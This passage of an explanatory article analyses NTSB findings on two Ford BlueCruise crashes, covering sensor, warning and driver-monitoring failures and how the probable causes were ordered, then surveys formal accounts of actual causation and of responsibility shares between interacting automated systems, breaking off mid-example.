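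The emergency brake was on in both cars, but neither car's software commanded it to brake. Much more is known about Philadelphia, where a module logged what the sensors detected. About 2 seconds before impact, the combined radar and camera system was tracking a moving vehicle ahead and to the right, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The log then shows no vehicle ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when the system detected a stationary vehicle 15 meters away, evidently the Elantra. The system gave this detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The camera software had detected no threat, so the NTSB thought the detection probably came from radar alone.

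Braking at that moment would have been too late, because full braking over the remaining distance would have taken only about 10 mph off the car's speed. The more important failure came earlier. A still image from the forward camera one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 meters ahead and what looks like a person beside it, but the log for that moment records no vehicle. The image was dark but included the Elantra, which suggests that the fault lay in how the software interpreted it. The emergency brake's pedestrian detection could not have helped either, because it worked only up to 50 mph.

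The collision warning required less certainty than automatic braking, but in the Philadelphia crash the software did not request a warning until the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to use it. There is no record of a warning in the San Antonio crash, and the driver did not remember one.

The cruise control, the warning and the emergency brake were poor backups for one another because they used the same forward sensors. If the radar and camera together fail to identify a stopped car, all three can fail at once.

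The driver monitoring system used a separate camera on the steering column. In San Antonio it gave two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. It sounded an alert only after the driver had looked away from the road continuously for 5 seconds, and any glance back of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The system classed the driver as attentive throughout the last 5 seconds, when he looked at the center screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, each followed by a glance at the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds).

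Euro NCAP, a European car-testing program, gives its top ratings only to cars that add up repeated glances away from the road and alert the driver when they total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count, and none of the driver's last glances at the road would have reset it. It is less clear whether another alert would have saved anyone, since the driver had just received two and gone back to the screen.

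In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-monitoring system gave an alert 26 seconds before impact. For the last 5 seconds, it recorded the driver as looking through the windshield. Its one photograph shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators later sat a man of similar height in another Mach-E at a Ford facility in Michigan and had him look at a phone held in that position. The system recorded his gaze as on the windshield every time. The driver was also drunk, which the system could not respond to because Ford had not designed it to detect drunkenness.

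Speed assistance would have made little difference in San Antonio, because drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit and the car was about 5 mph over. In Philadelphia, the NTSB inferred that it was off.

### What the recorders missed

The NTSB had to infer this because none of Ford's recorders stored whether speed assistance was on or what speed limit it had detected. Other gaps came from failed recordings or short recording times:

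| Recorder | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module, which contains the EDR | 5 seconds before the crash | 5 seconds before the crash |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds before, with one photograph | 5 seconds before, with one photograph |
| BlueCruise module: sensors, warnings and forward images | Nothing | 2 seconds before |
| General driving data sent to Ford by radio | Stopped about 5.5 minutes before | Nothing from the trip |
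| Driver-monitoring changes sent to Ford by radio | Last entry 6 seconds before | Last entry 23 seconds before |

Because of the two-second limit, the Philadelphia record does not show when the Genesis changed lanes. If it moved out of the way only at the last moment, it may have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's driver and sensors until then. The forward images are only 120 by 160 pixels, and the NTSB could not tell from them whether the Elantra's rear lights were on or reflecting the Ford's headlights.

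The Philadelphia module recorded that a collision warning was requested, but not whether the car displayed a message or sounded the chime. The gap does not affect the attribution here because the request came so late. If it had come three seconds before impact, investigators would have needed to know whether the driver ignored a warning or never received one.

### Why the drivers come first

The official statements share the same structure:

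| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond to the stationary vehicle because of distraction, likely from the navigation system, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving | The driver did not respond to the stationary vehicles because of alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
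| Contributing factor | The automation, including emergency braking, was unable to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle | The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone |
| Contributing factor | The Honda was in the center lane, possibly because its driver was impaired | Ford had not adequately integrated speed management with the automation, which permitted excessive speed |

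The NTSB does not explain the order. The most likely reason is that Level 2 automation leaves the driver to detect hazards, and the board believed that both drivers had the chance to do so. That belief is convincing for the San Antonio crash, where the road was straight and lit and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

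The evidence from Philadelphia is weaker. At the Ford's speed, the curve and crest of the road left the Elantra in view for about 5 seconds, and the Genesis may have blocked part of that view. The Genesis's driver avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would likely have had time to at least begin avoiding the Elantra, but it assumed a driver keeping to 45 mph, who would have had nearly 8 seconds.

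Two earlier cases suggest that the board does not always name people first in its probable cause. At Fort Totten, it began with the train control system, which was supposed to detect other trains. In Mountain View, the Tesla was a Level 2 car like the BlueCruise cars, but the board began with Autopilot, which had steered the car out of its lane towards the barrier. The BlueCruise cars stayed in their lanes. The board may therefore consider both whose task it was to prevent the accident and whether a system actively created the danger. This is a reasonable way to explain an accident, but it mixes responsibility for a task with causal contribution. Under the but-for test, the driver's inattention and the lack of timely emergency braking were both causes of the San Antonio crash, because correcting either would have prevented it.

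The NTSB's own report also contains a good argument against this order. It cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation, and notes that the probable cause in each of the board's earlier Level 2 investigations included driver inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance. When different drivers keep failing in the same way, the failure is partly a predictable result of the design. The board seems to accept this, because it addressed all six of its new recommendations to Ford or the federal government. In two of them it asks for better driver monitoring, which neither cause statement mentions.

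The NTSB says that it does not assign fault, though readers can easily take the order of causes for a ranking of blame. Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors separately charged the Philadelphia driver with DUI homicide, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The board's press release (NTSB, 2026) put "automation overreliance" in its headline and did not mention alcohol, so it gave a rather different impression from the formal statement.

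The lists of contributing factors are also inconsistent. The emergency brake did not act in either crash, but the statement lists this only for San Antonio, where the evidence is thinner. The surviving data from that car show that the software did not request braking, and the NTSB took this to mean that it had not detected a hazard. But in Philadelphia the software detected the Elantra and still did not request braking. The software in San Antonio could also have detected the hazard, perhaps much earlier, but the module that would have shown this recorded nothing. "Unable to detect and respond" therefore covers at least two possible faults, one in the sensing and one in how much certainty the software required before requesting braking. The phrase is also a poor description of the cruise control, which by Ford's design would not have slowed for the Honda even if it had detected it.

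### Why speed management counts in only one crash

Both Fords ran the same version of BlueCruise, which let drivers use hands-free mode without speed assistance. The NTSB criticized this in its findings on both crashes but named it as a contributing factor only in Philadelphia. That is consistent with the distinction between a dangerous tendency and an actual cause. In San Antonio, the most permissive speed assistance setting would have allowed the car's actual speed. In Philadelphia, the Ford was going far faster than that setting would have allowed in a 45 mph zone.

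How much speed assistance would have helped in Philadelphia depends on the design investigators imagine. If Ford had only required drivers to keep it on, the car could still have gone 65 mph. The NTSB accepts that the system would have helped only if it had also had a stricter limit. It found that at 45 mph, rather than 72, the warning and the emergency brake would have been "more likely" to alert the driver sooner or mitigate the crash. That would be enough under Annex 13, which requires only that the accident would have been less probable or less severe. To meet the Australian test, investigators would need to be more than 66% sure. They might be that sure about a car held to 45 mph, since Ford's emergency brake had done well in European tests with a stationary car at up to about 50 mph, but it would be much harder for a car going 65.

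The conclusion that speed assistance was off is also open to doubt. The NTSB reasoned that the system allows at most 20 mph over the limit, so it could not have let the car reach 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. But the car's map did not include the work zone and still gave the limit as 55 mph. Ford's system uses the camera's reading of a sign over the map's limit, and the NTSB judged that the camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs, which were clearly visible. If the camera missed them, the system would have used 55 mph and allowed up to 75 mph, so it could have been on the whole time. The fault would then have been in reading signs or updating maps, and requiring drivers to keep speed assistance on would not have slowed the car.

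## When does one system's decision count as a cause?

Safety boards mostly rely on versions of the but-for test. That test fails when either of two systems could have caused the harm alone, or when one system acted just before another would have. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause meant to handle such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still describes theirs as the most influential account of the subject. The definition's verdict depends on how investigators model the accident. Those who use the same model and the same facts will reach the same verdict, but those who choose different models may not, even if they agree on how the systems worked. Many objections to the definition concern this choice of model.

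### Causal models

The definition applies to a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses a forest fire as an example. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD).

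The equations work in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. Lightning makes FF equal 1, but a fire that starts in some other way does not make L equal 1. Exogenous variables, which might include the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, get their values from outside the model. A particular setting of these variables is called a context. In a model without feedback loops, the context determines every other value, so it represents what actually happened.

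In an intervention, the modeler replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates. To find out what would have happened without the match, the modeler sets MD to 0. If lightning struck and was enough on its own, FF is still 1.

Halpern argues that it is not circular to define causes with a model that already contains causal information, because the model's equations describe the effects of interventions, not which event caused which. For example, engineers can establish on a test track that a car stops if either of two systems brakes, without deciding what caused any particular crash.

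### The modified definition

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) sets three conditions for a cause. In the table, X = x is the candidate cause, φ is the outcome, M is the model and u is the context. The sign ⊨ means the statement after it is true in that model and context, ¬ means "not", and square brackets contain interventions.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
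|---|---|---|
| AC1 | The candidate cause and the outcome both happened. | (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ |
| AC2 | For some set of other variables W, changing X while holding W at its actual values w* would have prevented the outcome. | (M, u) ⊨ W = w* and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ |
| AC3 | The candidate contains nothing superfluous. | No strict subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2 |

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single factor that passes that test is a cause. Otherwise, the investigator applies the test while holding the facts in W as they were. Halpern and Pass (2025) summarize the idea in *Causality Without Causal Models*: A is a cause of B if, given some fact C that was true, B would not have happened but for A. The imagined situation that satisfies AC2 is called a witness.

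X can contain several variables, in which case each is "part of a cause". AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of X. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, the combination of dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The earlier versions had a looser AC2, which let the investigator set W to values it never had, provided the outcome still followed when X kept its real value. The 2001 version was too permissive. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading was a cause of death because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version tightened the condition to exclude A, but it had other odd results. If a candidate won an election 17–2, for example, adding a third candidate who received no votes made the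 two people who voted for the loser count as causes of the victory.

The 2015 version avoids both results because it allows only values that the variables actually took. It is also stricter, since Halpern proved that anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under both earlier versions. It is easier to compute, although searching every possible W could still take impractically long in a model with many variables.

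### Three small accidents

In the first accident, a car hits a stopped vehicle after the driving software, the emergency brake and the driver all fail to brake in time. Let S, E and D be 1 if the software, the emergency brake and the driver respectively brake in time, and 0 if they don't. Let C be 1 if there is a collision, so that C = 1 if S = E = D = 0, and C = 0 otherwise. In this accident S, E and D are all 0, so C is 1. Changing any one of them to 1 makes C equal 0, so each omission passes the but-for test and is a separate cause. The definition does not rank these causes.

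The equation is right only if each of the three could have prevented the collision on its own, and investigators need evidence for that. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford detected the stationary Elantra too late for braking to prevent the impact. If E means "brakes on detecting the Elantra", the equation is wrong and the emergency brake's inaction did not cause the collision. It may well be right if E means "brakes as soon as the Elantra comes into view".

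In the second accident, systems A and B both send a harmful command, and either command is enough to produce the harm. The equation is H = max(A, B), where H is 1 if the harm happens. Setting only A to 0 does not prevent the harm, even if B is held at its actual value of 1, because B's command is enough. Setting both to 0 prevents the harm, so the pair is the cause and each command is only part of it. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each command was a cause by itself, because the investigator could set the other to 0 when testing it. Halpern considers it arguably an advantage that the new version separates cases where either factor was enough from cases where both were necessary.

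Whether one system's decision counts as a cause can depend on quantities that investigators may not know. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, killing the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two companies together count as a cause. If it takes 80, the company that dumped 100 kilograms is the sole cause, and the other is not even part of one. The same arithmetic applies to two trading programs that together push a price below some threshold. An investigator who does not know the threshold cannot say whether the program that sold less was a cause.

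The third accident is a case of preemption. Systems A and B again send identical harmful commands, but an arbiter executes only one of them. It executes A's command if there is one, and B's only if A sends none. The model needs two more variables. XA is 1 if the arbiter executes A's command, and XB is 1 if it executes B's. The equations are XA = A, XB = min(B, 1 − XA) and H = max(XA, XB).

| Situation | A | B | XA | XB | H |
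|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A is silent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A is silent and XB stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B is silent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A fails the but-for test because, without A's command, the arbiter would have executed B's. But the arbiter did not execute B's command, and AC2 lets the investigator hold that fact fixed. With XB at 0, silencing A prevents the harm, so A is a cause. The same reasoning does not make B a cause, because the arbiter executed A's command and would have done so even if B had been silent. The pair fails AC3 because A alone is enough.

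This model has the same structure as a standard puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Halpern and Pass concede that holding selected facts fixed looks "somewhat ad hoc" at first, but they defend it as a way to isolate one route from cause to effect. If a borrower's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through the lender's prejudices about who repays, an analyst would study the salary route alone by holding the lender's view of the borrower's reliability constant. Holding XB at 0 likewise isolates the route from A's command to the harm.

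### The choice of variables

If the logs showed both commands but not which one the arbiter executed, an investigator might leave out XA and XB and write H = max(A, B). A and B together would then be the cause. Whether B counts as part of the cause therefore depends on whether the model includes the arbiter's choice.

Adding variables to a model can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. In the forest fire example, where either the lightning or the match was enough, Halpern adds variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". If we hold "match only" at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is now no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. Halpern considers this desirable, because a modeler who includes those variables presumably cares how the fire started. In a dispute between companies, though, each might model whichever mechanism favors its case.

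Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that under the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the answer to "is this a cause?" can switch between yes and no endlessly as a modeler adds variables, even if each addition preserves every relationship already in the model. Halpern found the result "somewhat disconcerting" but pointed out that the switching depends on the new variables taking abnormal values. If the modeler rules those values out, adding variables cannot turn a non-cause into a cause.

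*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) offers more practical guidance. Extra variables tend to change the verdict when they open a new path between the candidate cause and the outcome, and not when they only add steps to an existing path. XA and XB open a new path because A's command affects the harm partly by blocking B's. A modeler has good reason to accept a model when adding detail no longer changes the verdict.

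Halpern's broader reply is that people should be arguing about the model, and that lawyers already argue this way. This is fairly convincing for the arbiter, since engineers can check which command it executes first. It is less convincing when both sides agree on the engineering facts and disagree only about which details the model should include as variables.

### What counts as normal

Cases with identical equations can still seem to have different causes. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a drink and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as the one for two harmful commands. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is part of the cause of survival, although most people would say it did nothing. The same is true of a program that screens for harmful commands on a day when nobody sends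 any.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, address this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens, what a law or policy requires, or how a machine is supposed to work. A witness satisfies AC2 only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The witness for the antidote has poison in the drink and no antidote. They treat its normality as not comparable with that of the actual situation, so it does not qualify. The ranking can also grade causes, since a cause with a more normal witness counts as stronger.

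Some evidence suggests that people judge causes this way. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist with none to take an important message. Only assistants were allowed to take pens. Participants agreed that the professor had caused the problem, with an average rating of 2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, and disagreed that the assistant had. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and got 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

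In the Los Angeles collision, the robot and the taxi are both causes under the plain definition. If the robot faced a red hand, it would have been more normal for the robot to wait than for the taxi to wait at a green light, so the robot would be the stronger cause. Many people would agree, but this ranking depends on the traffic rules, which raises the question of fault. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this. They consider the equations objective, but write that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity". A safety board that wants to keep cause separate from blame could still use their method, as long as it reported the plain verdict and the ranking separately.

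In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour argue that adding normality to the definition spoils results the plain definition gets right. Their example is the thrown rocks, but the arbiter shows the same problem. In the witness for A, B sends a command, A is silent and the arbiter ignores B, which its designers built it never to do. If that is less normal than what happened, A is no longer a cause by itself, and A and B together become the cause instead. Halpern noticed this problem in the rock example and replied that the witness "does not seem so abnormal".

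An investigator could keep the verdict on A by ranking situations according to how many harmful commands the arbiter executes. Halpern and Hitchcock do something similar for a poisoner with a backup. But Halpern needs the opposite approach when an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right and the two tracks rejoin before the station. If the model has a separate variable for each track, switching the train counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern excludes this result because the witness has the switch set to the left but no train on the left track, which violates the equations just as the arbiter's witness does. Rosenberg and Glymour call these adjustments ad hoc, and they seem to be right on this point.

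### A follower that always obeys

Rosenberg and Glymour also object to the plain definition. A gang leader and an obedient henchman shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. The henchman fires if and only if the leader does. The leader is a cause because stopping the leader would have prevented both shots. The victim would still have died if only the henchman had been stopped, and AC3 rules out the pair as a cause because the leader alone is enough. Under this definition, the henchman is therefore not even part of a cause, which the reviewers call "a morally intolerable result".

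They accept that the same verdict makes sense for machines. If one component is stuck and a second copies it, replacing the first fixes the fault. Likewise, a trading program that copies another program's orders would not be named as a cause. That might satisfy someone looking for the quickest repair, but it would not satisfy a regulator deciding whether to allow copying.

Halpern's treatment of the forest fire suggests a solution. Suppose the model has separate variables for "only the leader shoots", "only the henchman shoots" and "both shoot". Stopping the henchman while holding "only the leader shoots" at its actual value of 0 now prevents the death, so the henchman is a cause too. This gives the answer the critics want, but it again makes the verdict depend on the choice of variables.

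### Whether omissions are causes

All three causes in the backstop accident are failures to act, and philosophers disagree about whether such failures can be causes. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the dispute with a neighbor who does not water someone's flowers during a hot spell. Beebee and Moore say that only the heat killed the flowers. Lewis and Schaffer count the neighbor's omission as a genuine cause, while Dowe and Hall give it a secondary status. McGrath says the answer depends on whether the neighbor was supposed to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock show that a suitable normality ranking can reproduce each position, so their method shows what the parties disagree about but does not settle who is right.

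A rule that omissions are never causes would be of little use for backstops, which usually fail by doing nothing. It would also be hard to apply to software, because a brake controller that sends the message "zero braking" fifty times a second could count as acting or as failing to act. A rule that omissions are always causes would be too broad, since it would include every device that could have prevented the crash, even one that nobody had installed.

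McGrath's position is the most natural for engineered systems because they usually have a specification. In the San Antonio crash, the driver was supposed to watch the road, while Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. On this view, the driver's inaction was a cause and the cruise control's was not, which fits the NTSB's decision to list the driver first. But a manufacturer could then reduce its product's causal role by promising less. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar worry about a neighbor known to be unreliable. They suspect that such a neighbor would be no less culpable, but that people might shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who relied on the neighbor.

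### Rival definitions

The main alternative is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. If either of two harmful commands would have been sufficient alone, each is a cause, not just part of one. Halpern (2008) objected in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that the test does not define "sufficient". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) defines it using the equations of a causal model, and traces causes through chains of direct steps. In the arbiter case, this approach also makes A a cause but not B, because only A's command is connected to the harm by such a chain.

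In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) argues that testing definitions of causation against intuitions about examples will never produce agreement. He combines six definitions of sufficiency with two readings of necessity, compares the twelve resulting definitions, and recommends one.

Other researchers have changed the framework around the definition. Halpern and Pass extend it to causes that involve beliefs or "either-or" statements, which the original cannot handle. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) shows how to express Halpern's notion of cause without searching for facts to hold fixed. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) gives two definitions of the primary cause of a change within a history of actions, one of which uses a modified but-for test, and proves them equivalent.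 According to *Counterfactual Spaces*, researchers are still proposing definitions and finding counterexamples, and some now argue that no single definition is enough.

### Agents that react to one another

In the small accidents above, A and B act without watching each other, but many automated systems choose their actions after observing what others have done. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) apply the modified definition to agents that act in sequence, each with only partial information. They argue that the definition doesn't account for why an agent acted, and propose two properties that a better definition should have.

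Counterfactual Eligibility requires that an action be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the witness (the counterfactual scenario) as it had in reality. Suppose that an assassin poisons a glass of water and would have tried again later if the glass had still been safe. To prevent the death, an investigator using only the but-for test has to cancel the first poisoning and also block the second attempt. The cause then consists of poisoning the water and later not poisoning it, which is absurd. The modified definition handles this example correctly by holding fixed that there was no second attempt, but it violates Counterfactual Eligibility in other cases.

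The other property, Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, requires that the cause and the facts held fixed together contain nothing superfluous, whereas AC3 requires this only of the cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine, and a watching assassin poisons whichever drink lacks it. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the poisoned wine is held fixed, the victim would have lived had the antidote gone into the wine, so the modified definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of death. But the assassin would have adapted to either choice. The assassin's action passes the but-for test by itself, so the bodyguard's choice and the assassin's action together are not minimal.

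Ranking by normality does not help here. If it is abnormal for the assassin to poison the drink with the antidote in it, the ranking rules out the witnesses for both actions and the death has no cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead start from a minimal set of changes that would have prevented the outcome. They count an action as part of the cause if the agent's information stays the same under those changes, and as a background condition if it doesn't.

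A test of the definitions used a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes, and examined 250 games that the two agents under study failed to win. In half of the games where the agents took 12 actions, the modified definition mislabeled at least two actions, judged by Counterfactual Eligibility. The but-for test mislabeled at least three in half of them. Most of these games had at least 13 causes under the modified definition, and in most of them at least four causes violated the minimality property. Correcting the violations sometimes changed the agents' calculated degrees of responsibility considerably.

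These figures measure disagreement with properties the researchers themselves proposed, so they are not independent evidence that the modified definition is wrong. The researchers also knew every agent's decision rules and every random factor in the game, which investigators of real accidents rarely do. Their own definition also has a weakness. It allows only agents' actions as causes or background conditions, so it cannot hold fixed the fact that the arbiter never executed B's command. If A and B send their commands without seeing each other's, the definition counts the pair as a cause, which again makes B part of a cause.

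## Can each system's contribution be expressed as a share?

The definition of actual cause sorts factors into causes and non-causes, so it lists the three failed backstops without ranking them. An insurer dividing a bill, or an engineer with time for only one repair, would want numbers. Researchers mostly use two measures, which often disagree. The degree of responsibility describes how close the outcome came to depending on one factor. The Shapley value divides a total among everything that contributed to it, so it is the only one of the two that gives a share.

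### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) explains its measure of responsibility using an election with 11 voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of his six voters could have reversed the result by switching, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any given vote decided the election, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In general, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

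The degrees do not have to add up to 1, because several factors can be decisive at once. They total 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that people allocate responsibility in a similar way, though the match is only qualitative.

The 2004 formula is based on the oldest version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives a different formula for Halpern's modified definition, which holds other variables fixed only at their actual values. The investigator adds the number of variables in the cause to the number held fixed, finds the smallest such total, and divides 1 by it. In the 11–0 election, the smallest cause consists of six votes, so each voter still gets 1/6.

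### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts and how the systems work. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

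Halpern's example of two companies that pollute a river shows how this works when a threshold is unknown. One dumps 100 kilograms and the other 60. Suppose the smaller polluter expected the larger one to dump its 100 kilograms, and thought it equally likely that 50, 80 or 120 kilograms would kill the fish. Under the modified definition, its degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if the threshold were 50 kilograms, 0 if it were 80 and 1 if it were 120. Its degree of blame is the average of these, 1/2. The same calculation gives the larger polluter 5/6.

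The result depends on whose knowledge counts. A doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure may have no blame by this measure, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known. With software, investigators have to choose between the inputs available to the program and what its developers knew, or should have known, when they tested it. Investigators can also use what they themselves know after the accident, but the average may then hide large differences between the possibilities. A figure of 1/2 for the smaller polluter would average one possibility in which it killed no fish and another in which its waste was decisive.

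### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his rule in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players can earn more together than apart. To apply it to an accident, imagine that every system starts out behaving properly and that they switch to their actual behavior one at a time. Each switch adds some amount of harm, possibly none. The amount can depend on which systems switched earlier, so the rule averages over every possible order. With n systems, the share of system i is:

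φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other systems, including the empty group. |S| is the number of systems in S, and v(S) is the harm that would have happened if only those systems had behaved as they actually did. The factorial term is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose an error in program A would have cost $10,000 by itself and an error in program B would have cost $20,000, but together they cost $90,000. A's error adds $10,000 if it is counted first and $70,000 if it is counted second, so A's share is the average, $40,000. B's share, calculated the same way, is $50,000.

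The usual argument for the rule is that it has four attractive properties, which Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, list for the effects of agents' decisions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- Invariance: an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing.
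- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group, and does not fall if those additions grow.

Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four.

### The three small accidents

The table shows both measures for the accidents used earlier to test the definition of cause. The harm is 1 if the accident happens and 0 if it does not.

| Accident | Degree of responsibility (2004) | Degree under the modified definition | Shapley value from outcomes alone |
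|---|---|---|---|
| Three backstops fail, and any one could have prevented the crash | 1 each | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| A and B both send harmful commands, and either is enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| An arbiter executes A's command and ignores B's | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 1/2, B: 0 | 1/2 each |

With the three backstops, the crash happens only if all of them fail. Changing any one would prevent it without any other changes, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the three could fail. The crash happens at the last failure, and each backstop is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a share of one third.

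When systems A and B each issue a command that is enough to cause the harm, the harm depends on A's command only if B's is removed. That requires one change besides the change to A, so A's 2004 degree of responsibility is 1/2. The modified definition also gives 1/2, because the cause contains two variables, one for each command. The Shapley calculation gives each system 1/2 as well, because it assigns all the harm to whichever command comes first, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

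In the preemption case, the Shapley value assigns B half of the harm even though the arbiter never executed B's command. The invariance property does not prevent this. B's command would have caused the harm if A had sent no command, so a calculation based only on outcomes treats B as a contributor. Investigators can correct the result by holding fixed the fact that the arbiter did not execute B's command. B then adds nothing, whichever system is added first, and A is assigned all of the harm. Investigators have to take that fact from the causal model because the Shapley formula cannot supply it.

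The two versions of the degree of responsibility give different results for A. Under the 2004 version, the investigator holds fixed that B's command was not executed. The harm then depends on A without any changes, so A's degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that this oddly requires the arbiter to ignore B's command even when A is silent. If investigators rule that out, they have to silence B instead, and A's degree falls to 1/2. The modified definition also gives 1/2, because it counts the fact held fixed, here that B's command was not executed.

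A's degree can fall further if more systems are standing by. Suppose a third system, C, had also sent the command, and the arbiter would have executed C's command if it had executed neither A's nor B's. An investigator using the modified definition must then hold two facts fixed, and A's degree drops to 1/3. If the investigator models the same accident with a single variable for "the arbiter executed some other system's command", A's degree is back to 1/2.

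### How far the numbers moved in a card game

The choice of definition can also considerably change how much responsibility each agent is assigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested definitions of cause on a version of the card game Goofspiel, examining 50 games at each of five deck sizes, from four to eight cards. They found frequent violations of their two properties, corrected those violations, and recalculated each agent's responsibility.

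The largest combined change in the two agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to turn causes into degrees. The total can exceed 100% because it adds the changes for both agents. These figures come from the most affected games, so a typical change may have been much smaller. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the least robust when the researchers moved mislabeled actions out of the causes, but removing causes with superfluous parts changed its results in only one of the 250 games.

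The ranking can change even under the same definition of cause, as it did in one five-card game. All four players matched every prize card, so the game ended in a 0–0 draw. The researchers found 19 combinations of causes and background conditions that explained why the agents had not won. Chockler and Halpern's method uses only the combination that gives an agent the highest degree of responsibility. The researchers also tried averaging over all the causes, then over the alternative cards each agent could have played, and then over the background conditions. As they included more information, the larger share of responsibility moved from one agent to the other.

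### Vehicles, clinicians and crowds

Real systems often affect only the probability of an accident. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two automated cars that approach a slippery junction and collide because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second 60%.

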